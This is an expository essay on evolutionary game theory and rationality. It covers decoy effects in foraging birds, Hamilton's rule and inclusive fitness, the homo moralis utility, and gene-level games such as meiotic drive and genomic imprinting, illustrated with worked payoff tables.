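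The same bird would also appear to be influenced by a decoy. If all three places are available, its best plan is to start at A and go to C if necessary. Adding C to a choice between A and B makes the bird switch from B to A, although it does not go to C first. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston published a related model in which an animal that maximises its rate of feeding can violate both transitivity and independence. The animal's current options indicate what will be available soon, so an option can affect its choice even if the animal does not take it.

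### Are the choices consistent after all?

The bird's behaviour looks inconsistent only if we describe its choice as "A or B". If we describe whole plans, such as "A now, then C if necessary", each plan has one probability of survival, and the bird always picks the plan with the highest probability. Veit, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, says we should judge the strategy and not the individual choice. Veit also gives the example of a man who visits a buffet three times and takes steak, then salad, then peaches. Nobody would call him irrational, because after the steak he is less hungry for another one.

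As with the animals that sample a poorer food source, the difficulty is that redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* gives the example of a person who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange on Tuesday. Her choices are consistent if Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple count as different options.

A claim about the animal's state or future can be tested, however, if it predicts the effect of changing them experimentally. In the example above, a bird that has learned to recognise its last trip of the day should choose C over B, B over A and C over A, so its choices should no longer form a circle. If the bird learns from a signal that C will be open later, it should start at A instead of B, even if C is closed now. If it still chooses in a circle on its last trip, this explanation is wrong for that bird.

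Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik ran a test of this kind with starlings in 2004. They suspected that decoys had changed animals' preferences in earlier experiments by changing how well fed the animals were. A bird that trains with a poor option in the set gets less food, and a hungrier bird may choose differently. The decoys shifted the starlings' preferences when the birds' food intake differed, but not when the researchers evened it out.

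That result supports the hunger explanation for starlings in that experiment. It does not show that hunger explains the results with hummingbirds or jays, which would need the same control. The ranking rule is a serious alternative for the hummingbirds because it predicts which flower each decoy will make more attractive. Differences in hunger alone do not predict that two decoys with the same small amount of sugar will shift preferences in opposite directions.

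Bateson expects that behaviour which looks economically irrational will turn out to serve fitness once we see it in its full ecological context. But Bateson explains that behavioural ecologists assume this rather than test it. They test which quantity an animal maximises in the short run, such as energy gained per hour. This approach has been productive in studying foraging, but finding that animals maximise particular quantities doesn't show that every inconsistency in their behaviour is useful.

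A recent model focuses on how animals perceive their options rather than on the options themselves. In *Perceptual rationality*, Salahshour (2025) models agents who always play a Nash equilibrium of the game they perceive. Suppose five of them can each pay 1 into a common pot, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among them. Each contribution returns only 0.6 to the contributor, so a selfish agent who perceives the payoffs correctly will pay nothing. An agent who perceives the return as 0.7 and the cost as 0.5 will contribute. The true payoffs determine who reproduces, and the perceptions evolve. Agents with quite different perceptions can coexist, and their shares of the population can keep changing.

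The model shows that inherited misperception could make agents behave differently even if they all respond rationally to what they perceive. It contains no observations of animals. To apply the model to animals, researchers would have to measure their perceptions separately from the behaviour they wanted to explain, as with people's payoffs.

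## Does natural selection make organisms act as if they were maximising something?

Strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation, but the equation assumes that organisms meet at random. If organisms of the same type tend to meet one another, selection can favour a strategy that does worse than the alternative against every opponent. An organism with such a strategy does not act as if it were maximising its own number of offspring, though it may act as if it were maximising something else.

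### Selection for a dominated strategy

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, study a prisoner's dilemma in a very large population. Each organism inherits its type unchanged from a single parent and interacts with one partner. An altruist pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, and a selfish organism does nothing. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the payoffs to the organism in the row are:

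| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 2 | −1 |
| **Selfish** | 3 | 0 |

Selfishness pays 1 more whatever the partner does, so altruism is strictly dominated, and under random pairing it dies out.

Now suppose organisms tend to meet others of their own type. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the probability that a selfish organism's partner is one. If *r* is 1/2 and half the population are altruists, three-quarters of the altruists have altruistic partners, but only a quarter of the selfish organisms do. Altruists then earn ¾ × 3 − 1 = 1.25 on average and selfish organisms earn ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so altruism spreads.

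More generally, if *p* is the share of altruists, an altruist has an altruistic partner with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a selfish organism has one with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is *r* whatever the value of *p*. Altruists therefore gain *rb* more from their partners' help, on average, than selfish organisms do, but lose *c* by helping, so altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. When altruists meet each other more often than chance would predict, it is usually because relatives inherit copies of the same genes. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so *b* must be more than twice *c*.

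The philosopher Brian Skyrms explained in 1994 how selection differs from standard rational choice. A player's choice does not change what her partner does, so she evaluates both acts using the same probability that the partner will help. A dominated act then always looks worse. Selection depends instead on the average payoffs of the organisms with each trait, and altruists have different partners from selfish organisms. Skyrms pointed out that this calculation has the same form as Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on her performing it.

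Jeffrey's theory is controversial as advice to people. Suppose a woman plays the prisoner's dilemma with her identical twin, who usually chooses as she does. If she helps, that is evidence that her twin will help too, but it does not cause her twin to do so, and many philosophers therefore think she should still be selfish. This objection does not apply to selection, because if altruists have better partners and leave more offspring, altruism spreads whether or not it would be a rational choice.

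### Counting the partner's payoff

Okasha and Martens ask whether rational players with some other utility would behave as selected organisms do. They test each candidate utility by comparing the Nash equilibria among players who have it with the outcome of selection. If each player's utility is its own payoff, both players are selfish in the only equilibrium, however large *r* is, so this candidate fails.

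Suppose instead that a player's utility is her own payoff plus *r* times her partner's. With *r* at 1/2, the table becomes:

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Selfish** | 2.5 | 0 |

Altruism is now better by 0.5 in both columns. In general it is better by *rb* − *c*, because helping lowers the player's own payoff by *c* and adds *b* to the other player's payoff, which she weights by *r*. Mutual altruism is therefore the only equilibrium exactly when *rb* > *c*, and mutual selfishness is the only one when *rb* < *c*. If *rb* = *c*, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and selection favours neither type.

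This utility resembles Hamilton's inclusive fitness. He started from an organism's own number of offspring, removed the effects of help or harm from others, and added the organism's effects on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. By his definition, an altruist in this game scores *rb* − *c* and a selfish organism scores 0, whatever the partner does. With the numbers above, both scores in the left-hand column are 2.5 lower than in the table, and the right-hand column is the same. A player cannot affect which column she is in, so lowering both left-hand scores by the same amount changes neither her best responses nor the equilibria. We therefore cannot tell from organisms' behaviour which of these two quantities they act as if they were maximising.

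### A bonus for two altruists

So far, the effects of two organisms' acts add up. Suppose instead that when two altruists meet, each gets a bonus *d*, perhaps because together they can catch prey that neither could catch alone. Let *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *r* = 1/4 and *d* = 2. Without the bonus, altruism would die out, because *rb* is 0.75, which is less than *c*. With the bonus, two altruists get 4 each, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which altruism is the best response to altruism.

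An altruist's average payoff is now 5(¼ + ¾*p*) − 1 = 0.25 + 3.75*p*, and a selfish organism's is 3 × ¾*p* = 2.25*p*. Altruists do better by 0.25 + 1.5*p*, which is positive at every frequency, so altruism takes over from any starting point.

If players add a quarter of their partner's payoff to their own, their utilities are:

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 5 | −0.25 |
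| **Selfish** | 2.75 | 0 |

Mutual altruism is an equilibrium, but so is mutual selfishness, because a player who switches to altruism alone sees their payoff fall from 0 to −0.25. The players could therefore remain selfish where selection would make the whole population altruistic. The outcomes differ because a player who switches alone never gets the bonus, whereas even a very rare altruist meets another a quarter of the time. That adds ¼ × 2 = 0.5 to the altruist's average payoff, turning a disadvantage of 0.25 into an advantage of 0.25.

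Okasha and Martens remove the mismatch with a utility that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. A player's utility is *r* times what she would get if both players acted as she does, plus (1 − *r*) times what she actually gets. An altruist with a selfish partner, for example, has a utility of ¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−1) = 0.25:

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 4 | 0.25 |
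| **Selfish** | 2.25 | 0 |

Altruism is now better in both columns, so mutual altruism is the only equilibrium. If the partner is an altruist with probability *p*, altruism is better by 0.25 + 1.5*p*, which equals its advantage under selection.

The match also holds when two helpers get in each other's way, which makes *d* negative. For example, if *b* is 3, *c* is 1, *r* is 1/2 and *d* is −0.8, selection maintains a stable population with 25 per cent altruists. Players with the 1979 utility also have a mixed equilibrium at 25 per cent, while players who add half their partner's payoff to their own have one at about 42 per cent.

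In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) proves that the 1979 utility works for every symmetric two-player game with two strategies. In one of his examples, two players get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing otherwise. When relatedness, *r*, is above 1/2, selection favours H even if it is rare, because its bearers meet each other often enough. But if players add *r* times their partner's payoff to their own, every payoff is multiplied by 1 + *r*, so both choosing L remains an equilibrium. Under the 1979 utility, both choosing L is no longer an equilibrium when *r* exceeds 1/2.

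Paternotte's example does not establish his further claim that the match fails in a game with three strategies. He concludes that the most cooperative type is evolutionarily stable only at some levels of relatedness, although it is always an equilibrium under the 1979 utility. But by his own formulas, that type is the fittest at every level of relatedness once the cooperative gene makes up more than half of the gene pool.

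Hamilton's rule also holds when there is a bonus if we redefine the cost and benefit as statistical averages in the current population. (Birch and Okasha (2015) warn that the name "Hamilton's rule" covers several different formulations.) In the example with a bonus of 2, the "cost" of altruism is then 0.6 when altruists are very rare and −0.6 when nearly everyone is an altruist. Okasha and Martens accept the redefined rule but do not think it describes a goal that organisms act as if they had. A goal has to stay the same while gene frequencies change, because otherwise the claim that organisms pursue it would be trivial. Paternotte replies that *r* is itself a statistic about the population, and that economists allow all sorts of weights in utility functions. But Okasha and Martens assume that *r* stays constant, and they agree that a utility containing *r* would make little sense if *r*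 changed.

### Grafen's argument

Many biologists believe that organisms tend to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) gave what he describes as the first fully explicit argument for this belief. He compares a mathematical description of how gene frequencies change in a population with one of a decision-maker choosing the strategy with the highest expected inclusive fitness.

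Grafen proves a correspondence between changes in gene frequencies and organisms maximising their inclusive fitness. If every organism uses the best strategy available, gene frequencies are not expected to change, and no mutant with another available strategy could spread. If all the organisms do equally well but could do better, gene frequencies are still not expected to change, but some possible mutant would spread. If some organisms do better than others, genes become more common to the extent that they are associated with higher inclusive fitness. Conversely, if gene frequencies are not expected to change and no possible mutant could spread, every organism must be maximising its inclusive fitness.

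The decision-maker in this argument has correct initial beliefs about its uncertain surroundings, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the act with the highest expected value. An organism at such an equilibrium behaves as if it did all this, however simple the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Grafen does not claim that inclusive fitness must rise over time, because genetic complications can prevent it from rising even when gene frequencies change in the direction of higher inclusive fitness.

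His proof requires that the effects of different organisms' acts on a recipient add up and that each effect depend only on what the actor does. An act's effect on fitness must not depend on how common the act is, and the organisms must face the same problems on average. The bonus in Okasha and Martens's example breaks the first two requirements.

Grafen himself gives an example in which the usual method, counting offspring, gives the wrong answer. In some social wasps, sisters found nests together. A female could have two daughters of her own, or she could help her sister have four instead of two. If she values each of her sister's daughters at three-quarters of one of her own, she gives up 2 and gains 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose four daughters have a 60 per cent chance of founding a nest together and two have only a 10 per cent chance. Counted in successful nests, she gives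 up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help. The answer changes because the third and fourth daughters raise the chance of founding a nest by much more than the first two do.

Grafen defends the assumption of additive effects partly by arguing that small effects approximately add up. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that the principle is technically difficult to establish in a fully general model, but argue that studying social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it. However, a field biologist who finds that an animal's behaviour does not maximise its inclusive fitness cannot conclude that the behaviour is poorly adapted, because Okasha and Martens's model shows that such behaviour can be an evolutionary equilibrium.

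### Self-interest, group interest and rivalry

Relatives who live close together also compete for the same food and nesting places. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) include this competition in a model of a population divided into small patches, where some offspring migrate and the others compete for places where they were born. They ask whether there is a utility function whose Nash equilibria are exactly the strategies that no mutant can invade.

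They found no simple utility that works in general. A mutant's success depends on how well its descendants do over many generations in the same patch. Behaviour that affects how many of them survive there also changes how often they meet one another. Relatedness therefore depends partly on the mutant's own behaviour, whereas an individual's utility treats relatedness as fixed.

Lehmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with pairs of neighbours in a game similar to Cournot's. They test a utility equal to an individual's own fitness plus *r* times its neighbour's. At one level of activity, a slight change has no first-order effect on this utility or on a mutant's success, but such a point can be a maximum or a minimum. When few offspring migrate, some payoffs prevent any mutant from invading at this level, although an individual with that utility would choose a different one. With other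 payoffs, the individual would stay at this level, although mutants can invade.

The result is much more positive if selection is weak, which means that behaviour has only a small effect on reproduction. Relatedness is then almost the same as if everyone were equally fit, and one kind of utility works for every game. Write *V*(*x*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. With two individuals per patch, the utility is

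(1 − λ)(1 − *r*)*V*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − λ)*r* *V*(*x*, *x*) + λ(1 − *r*)[*V*(*x*, *y*) − *V*(*y*, *x*)],

where λ measures how strongly neighbours compete, from 0 to 1. The first term is self-interest. The second is group interest, because *V*(*x*, *x*) is what each would get if both acted alike. The third is local rivalry, because it depends on how much better off an individual is than its neighbour.

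Rivalry can cancel the effect of relatedness. In the prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and *r* at 1/2, Hamilton's rule favours altruism. But under the formula, altruism is better by 0.5 − 2.5λ, so it is favoured only if λ is below 0.2. In one life cycle that Lehmann and colleagues consider, one adult per patch dies at a time. If a third of the offspring migrate, *r* is 1/2 and λ is 2/7, which is too high for altruism to be favoured. The benefit would have to be more than four times the cost, rather than more than twice, as Hamilton's rule requires.

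This result does not cover traits that change how far organisms migrate. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that different utilities can lead to the same behaviour, so the three terms are only one way of describing the organisms' apparent goal.

### *Homo moralis*

If neighbours do not compete, λ is zero and the formula becomes the 1979 utility. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, arrived at this utility by asking which preferences would evolve. In their model, people choose the acts they prefer, but material payoffs determine whose preferences spread. Although nobody can see a partner's preferences, people with the same preferences may meet more often than by chance, because they tend to interact with family, neighbours, schoolmates or people of the same religion.

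Suppose that everyone plays *y* and a rare mutant plays *x*. If σ is the probability that the mutant meets another mutant, its average payoff is

(1 − σ)*V*(*x*, *y*) + σ*V*(*x*, *x*).

If people already have this expression as their utility, in equilibrium they play the act that maximises it, and no mutant can do better. Alger and Weibull call a person with a utility of this form *homo moralis* and the weight on the second term the degree of morality. Evolution favours a degree equal to σ. The extremes are *homo oeconomicus*, with a degree of 0, who cares only about their own payoff, and *homo kantiensis*, with a degree of 1, who does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

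*Homo moralis* differs from an altruist. In Paternotte's coordination game, when both players are choosing L, an altruist, who cares about their partner's payoff, will not switch to H alone, because both would then get nothing. *Homo moralis* will switch if their degree of morality is above 1/2, because that degree is the weight they give to what would happen if both switched.

*Homo moralis* can also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose different acts and nothing if they choose the same one. *Homo kantiensis* assigns a value of 0 to either act, because both players would get nothing if they both chose it. But it assigns a value of 1/2 to tossing a coin, because two players who toss coins choose different acts half the time. *Homo kantiensis* is consistently maximising a well-defined quantity, yet it strictly prefers a gamble to all of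 the gamble's possible outcomes, which a person who maximises expected utility never does.

Alger and Weibull note that *homo moralis* would give money away in dictator games, as people do in experiments. But a dislike of inequality would also produce such gifts, so they are weak evidence for *homo moralis* preferences. People with other preferences also do equally well if they act the same way. And if people could see one another's preferences, other preferences might spread. For example, a responder known to dislike unequal offers might receive better ones.

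### The dispute over "folk" inclusive fitness

Biologists still disagree about whether to include Hamilton's "stripping" step. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, would leave it out. They propose that organisms evolve to maximise *X* + *rY*, where *X* is the number of offspring an organism has, including any it owes to others' help, and *Y* is the number of extra offspring it causes relatives to have. Textbooks often define inclusive fitness this way, although theorists have long considered that definition a mistake, so Fromhage and Jennions call it "folk inclusive fitness".

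Their main complaint about stripping is that it gives the wrong answer for animals that can breed only with help. Suppose in each pair one animal breeds and the other helps, and together they raise two young. If we strip away every offspring that depended on help, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2*r*. Helping then looks better than breeding, which is absurd. In folk inclusive fitness, the breeder scores 2 and the helper 2*r*, so breeding is better unless the two are clones.

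Fromhage and Jennions also argue that a population can be stable only if its members already maximise folk inclusive fitness. A gene that always affects its carriers changes the behaviour of relatives who share it, which they call the "mirror effect". But a gene that rarely has any effect changes one organism's behaviour while its relatives usually carry on as before. We consider the same kind of change, by one player alone, when we test for a Nash equilibrium. If such a change raises the organism's folk inclusive fitness, the gene will spread.

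In one example, *b* is 3, *c* is 1, *r* is 1/2, and two helpers interfere with each other so badly that *d* is −1.2. If a rare gene makes its carriers always help, a carrier meets another carrier half the time. Two carriers get 0.8 each, and a carrier with a selfish partner gets −1, for an average of −0.1. The gene cannot invade a selfish population, whose members get 0. But a gene that makes its carriers help only once in a thousand encounters spreads, because two carriers almost never help in the same encounter. Each act of helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to a partner who carries the gene half the time, so the gene gains 0.5 on average.

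In Okasha and Martens's model, where an organism's type is fixed, this selfish population is stable. So the utility that matches selection depends on which mutations can arise. Fromhage and Jennions think that rarely expressed mutations will arise eventually, but they accept that maximising folk inclusive fitness does not guarantee stability. In the earlier example with a bonus of 2, a selfish organism cannot raise its folk inclusive fitness if it alone switches to helping, but a gene that makes all its carriers help can still invade.

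In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reject both the complaint about stripping and the proposed replacement. They argue that Hamilton's definition removes only social effects that differ from the population average, such as unusual help from relatives who share a mutant gene, and keeps the help that everyone receives. In the breeding example, an animal that becomes more likely to help loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gains 2*r* through its partner. The total, −2 + 2*r*, is negative unless the two are clones, so inclusive fitness also favours breeding. Wild and West apply the same reasoning to termites. If a queen with *f* offspring changed places with a worker, the queen would lose *f* − *rf* and the worker would gain as much, so inclusive fitness does explain why it is better to be a queen.

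Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues give another example in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*. A father can save only one of his two drowning children. He raised one with help from others and the other without it. If stripping removed the child he had help with from his inclusive fitness, he should save the other. Wild and West answer that past help is already part of his situation when he chooses, so he has no reason to prefer either child.

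Wild and West's main objection to folk inclusive fitness is that it counts some offspring twice. Suppose a gene makes its carriers give up *c* offspring so that their full siblings have *b* more in total. On average, a carrier also receives ½*b* from siblings who share the gene, so its own reproduction changes by ½*b* − *c*. Folk inclusive fitness then adds ½*b* for the help the carrier gives, for a total of *b* − *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, this total is +1, which would mean that the gene spreads. The correct figure is ½*b* − *c* = −½, so the gene declines.

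Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this objection. They compare one organism's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that organism alone had not acted, rather than comparing organisms that have the gene with organisms that lack it. The help it receives from siblings is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves ½*b* − *c*. Wild and West accept that this gives the right answer here, but they regard it as a correction that leads back to inclusive fitness. They see no benefit in counting extra offspring and then subtracting them.

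Wild and West also say that an organism "can only maximize something that it can control". Folk inclusive fitness does not meet this condition because it includes offspring that result from others' actions. Fromhage and Jennions had argued earlier that no part of an organism's reproduction is wholly outside its influence, since even an animal that receives help has to turn that help into offspring.

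Wild and West's requirement of full control is stricter than the one game theorists use, which is that a player controls her own strategy. A player in the Hawk–Dove game does not fully control her payoff, because it also depends on her opponent, but she can still choose the strategy that maximises it given what the opponent does. Full control matters more if we want to use folk inclusive fitness to compare organisms, because one with helpful relatives may score highly through their help alone.

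The two sides also treat bonuses differently. Wild and West assume weak selection and divide the bonus equally between the two cooperators. If the population mixes completely, so that *r* is zero and neighbours do not compete especially with each other, their rule predicts that altruists will be more common in the long run when *d*/2 > *c*. A bonus (*d*) of 3 and a cost (*c*) of 1 meet this condition, but a large selfish population would still resist rare altruists, because the altruists would almost never meet each other. The rule therefore predicts which type will be more common over time, not whether organisms at an equilibrium are maximising anything.

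## Can genes be treated as players?

Lehmann and colleagues found no simple utility that individuals in general act as if they were maximising. In their model, selection instead maximises a property of genes called invasion fitness, which is the growth rate of a rare mutant gene. A strategy lasts if no such mutant can grow faster than the gene it would replace, so a gene can be treated as if its goal were to maximise invasion fitness. Genes may therefore make better players than organisms do.

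### The gene's-eye view

Richard Dawkins made the idea of genes as players famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Sexual organisms do not copy themselves, because each offspring gets a new combination of half of each parent's genes, and that combination breaks up when the offspring reproduces. But cells copy each version of a gene, or allele, almost without error, so an allele can last for thousands of generations. Over that time, even a small effect on its rate of copying can make it common. Alleles affect their own copying by influencing the bodies that carry them, and these influences serve as their strategies. If an allele makes birds call when they see a hawk, for example, calling is its strategy.

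Genes have no goals, which is an objection to treating them as players, but Dawkins argued in 1982 that the same objection applies equally to organisms. He wrote that individuals do not consciously try to maximise anything either, and that "exactly the same 'as if' logic" covers both.

A single copy of an allele is a poor choice of player because it dies with its cell and most of the benefit it produces may go to copies in other bodies. The evolutionary biologist David Haig uses the term "strategic gene" for a gene considered as a player. Its strategies are the effects that different alleles could have. Its payoff is invasion fitness, which Van Cleve explains as the average number of new copies across all the bodies in which a mutant allele occurs. An allele for helping siblings can have high invasion fitness for the same reason that it can raise inclusive fitness.

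The statement that lasting genes maximise invasion fitness is close to a definition, because a gene lasts if no available mutant would grow faster. The same is true of the statement that a consistent person maximises her utility. To make a prediction, a biologist has to work out the payoffs.

The word "selfish" also causes confusion because biologists use it in two senses. *Evolutionary game theory: molecules as players* (Bohl, Hummert and colleagues, 2014) points out that in Dawkins's sense every gene is selfish, including those that benefit the whole body. In the narrower sense, only genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome are selfish. These genes are the main reason to distinguish a gene's payoff from an organism's.

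### A worked example of unfair transmission

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene and pass each copy to half of their eggs or sperm. Some alleles get into more than half, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose an allele D enters 90 per cent of the eggs or sperm of parents with one D and one normal copy. Suppose also that offspring with two copies of D die before they can breed, and that all other offspring are equally healthy.

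We can treat the two copies that meet in a fertilised egg as players. A copy's payoff is the number of copies it passes on, on a scale where a fair share from a healthy body counts as 1. In a mixed carrier, D gets 90 per cent instead of 50, or 1.8 times a fair share, and the normal copy gets the remaining 0.2. The payoffs to the copy in the row are:

| | Other copy is D | Other copy is normal |
|---|---|---|
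| **D** | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Normal** | 0.2 | 1 |

*Random and non-random mating populations* (Sarkar, 2015) uses payoffs of the same form but allows the amount of drive to differ between males and females.

The game has the structure of Hawk–Dove, with D as Hawk. D does better against a normal copy, and a normal copy does better against D. If D makes up a share *x* of all eggs and sperm, and these unite at random, the average payoffs are:

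- D: 1.8(1 − *x*)
- Normal: 0.2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 − 0.8*x*

They are equal when *x* is 0.8. An allele that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent in the ninth generation and then levels off at 80 per cent. At that frequency, 64 per cent of fertilised eggs have two copies of D and die, so average fitness has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Eight out of nine survivors carry D, although it benefits none of them. The gene-level game is at its mixed equilibrium despite this loss of fitness.

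Different fitness values produce different games, and Bohl and colleagues review a 2012 article in which Arne Traulsen and Floyd Reed distinguished four cases. If two copies of D reduced fitness to 0.3 instead of killing the carrier, D would also be the better strategy against D, because 0.3 is more than the 0.2 that the normal allele gets. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and D would replace the normal allele completely.

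Suppose that D halves its carriers' fitness whether they have one copy or two. D then gets only 0.9 against a normal copy, so it cannot spread when it is rare. But it gets 0.5 against itself, where a normal copy would get 0.1, which makes this a coordination game like the stag hunt. D takes over if its starting frequency is above 20 per cent. In the remaining case, one copy of D halves fitness and two copies kill the carrier, so the normal allele does better against both alleles and D disappears whatever its starting frequency.

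Traulsen and Reed also considered a third allele that resists drive. If resistance lowers fitness, the three alleles can replace one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. D replaces the normal allele, the resistant allele replaces D, and the normal allele replaces the resistant one once drive has disappeared.

The *t* haplotype of house mice, a group of genes inherited together, resembles the example. It produces a poison that harms a male's sperm and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying the haplotype. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies. The *t* haplotype drives only in males, so the example has to be adjusted. If male carriers pass on a lethal driver 90 per cent of the time and female carriers pass it on half the time, it settles at a level where 60 per cent of sperm and a third of eggs carry it, and a fifth of embryos die.

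Wild mice are unlikely to match these figures. In *Analysis of a general population genetic model of meiotic drive*, Hartl (1970) solved a model meant to help explain the mouse case, but called it only a very rough approximation. Mice tend to breed in small family groups, where chance matters too much for a model of a large, freely mixing population to fit them well.

Drive can also occur without poison. In *Games in Tetrads*, Haig (2010) considers the four cells a plant produces by meiosis. If the plant has one D copy and one normal copy, two cells carry D and two carry the normal copy. One of the four positions might be privileged, so that a D there makes the other three cells abort, including the other one with D, and uses their resources. Without the abortions, D would have had two surviving cells, each with a fitness of 1, and the parent would have had four. D therefore gains if the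 single survivor's fitness is above 2, but the parent gains only if it is above 4. Between 2 and 4, D spreads although the parent reproduces less.

In seed plants and animals, usually only one of the four products of a female's meiosis survives. Biologists have explained this as a way for the parent to give each embryo enough food. Haig's calculation shows that selection on the surviving cell could have produced the same outcome under less restrictive conditions, though this does not establish that it did.

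Researchers can also test some game-theoretic predictions about genes against sequenced genomes. Bacteria contain short stretches of DNA, called insertion sequences, that can cut themselves out and move elsewhere. If two of them lie on either side of another gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, they can move separately, or together with the gene between them. According to Bohl and colleagues, Andreas Wagner calculated in 2006 that moving together is an ESS only under unrealistic conditions, although it may persist briefly when a new threat such as an antibiotic appears. He then examined 28 families of insertion sequences in more than 200 bacterial genomes and found that closely spaced pairs were no more common than expected by chance. This agrees with his model but is weak evidence for it, because the lack of pairs could have other explanations.

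### Why other genes often suppress a driver

D gains while harming nearly every other gene in the body. A gene on another chromosome enters half of a parent's eggs or sperm whether or not D drives, so it gains nothing from the drive. But any offspring that inherits two copies of D dies, and the other genes it carries are lost with it.

At the equilibrium in the example, 80 per cent of eggs and sperm carry D. A parent with one copy of D passes it on 90 per cent of the time, so 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of its offspring inherit two copies and die, and 28 per cent survive. If a suppressor mutation on another chromosome restores fair transmission, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent die and 60 per cent survive. The suppressor spreads because it more than doubles the number of such a parent's offspring that survive.

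The advantage of suppression depends on how much harm the driver does. If two copies of D reduced survival by only 10 per cent, restoring fair transmission would save at most four offspring in a hundred. Scott and West conclude more generally, in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, that the more a selfish gene affects individuals, the more likely other genes are to suppress it and the faster suppression spreads. They add that selection on selfish genes favours larger effects on individuals, which makes suppression more likely. If they are right, behavioural ecologists can often treat organisms as maximisers even though their genes have conflicting interests.

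Genes close to a driver on the same chromosome are an exception, because they usually travel with it and share its advantage. Haig explains that many drivers consist of two neighbouring genes, one that kills and one that gives resistance to the killer. Chromosomes exchange segments during meiosis, and an exchange between these two genes can separate them. Haig and Alan Grafen showed in 1991 that selection on genes elsewhere favours more such exchanges. But selection also favours inversions, in which a stretch of chromosome is reversed, because they keep the two genes together. The outcome depends partly on which kind of mutation comes first.

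Suppression can also take a very long time. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* notes that suppressors should evolve quickly against any driver that kills sperm or eggs, yet some of these drivers have lasted for millions of years.

### Copies from the mother and copies from the father

Genes can have conflicting interests even when each is equally likely to be passed on. Suppose a mother has several offspring by different fathers, and a foetus could take more food from her. The extra growth would raise the foetus's own expected number of offspring by 0.3 but lower the combined number expected for the mother's other young by 0.8. An allele the foetus inherited from its mother has an even chance of being in each of the others, so it gains 0.3 and loses 0.4, a net loss of 0.1. An allele from its father gains the full 0.3, because it is absent from the others unless their fathers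 also have it.

If a gene worked the same way whichever parent it came from, selection could respond only to the average of these effects. But in genomic imprinting, some genes carry chemical marks that show which parent they came from and affect whether the cell uses them. Haig argues that this allows selection to favour a conditional strategy, such as "be active if inherited from a father, and silent if inherited from a mother". Maternally and paternally inherited alleles are not separate lineages, since an allele inherited from a father in one generation may be inherited from a mother in the next.

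Suppose the maternal copy of a gene does best if the foetus makes 60 units of a growth factor, and the paternal copy does best with 100. If each copy produces 40, the total is 80, so the maternal copy would benefit from producing less and the paternal copy from producing more. The only equilibrium is for the maternal copy to be silent and the paternal copy to produce all 100, because neither can then gain by changing. In mice, the gene for the growth factor IGF2 is active mainly in the paternal copy, as predicted. A gene that helps to remove IGF2 is active mainly in the maternal copy.

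The explanation depends on how animals mate. If all of a mother's young have the same father, both copies have an even chance of being in each sibling and the conflict disappears. It also depends on the risks of growth. Bohl and colleagues describe a model by Sakai in which selection favours imprinting only when overgrowth makes abortion harmful enough. When the harm is low, there is no conflict between the genes.

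### Genes as partners in a coordination game

In the drive game, the players are two copies that could occupy the same position on a chromosome. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) instead treats the positions as players. Each position's strategies are the alleles that can occupy it, and the shares of those alleles in the population form its mixed strategy. Every position gets the same payoff, the fitness of the whole organism. Computer scientists call this a coordination game because the players' interests coincide completely.

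Consider organisms that have only one copy of each gene. Suppose that two genes affect fitness as follows:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| **A₂** | 1.00 | 1.05 |

If A₁ and B₁ each have a share of 20 per cent, and alleles combine at random, A₁ has an average fitness of 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 1.02. A₂ averages 1.04, and the population averages 1.036. A₁'s share in the next generation is its current share times its average fitness, divided by the population's average fitness, or 0.2 × 1.02 / 1.036 = 19.7 per cent. A₁ becomes rarer, although it is part of the best combination, because it seldom occurs with B₁.

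Computer scientists call this way of adjusting shares the multiplicative weights algorithm and use it for many kinds of learning and prediction. It belongs to the same family as the running-total rule that brings a learner's average regret to zero. Researchers have discovered the algorithm repeatedly, according to IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014), which reports a commentary by three of the institute's population geneticists.

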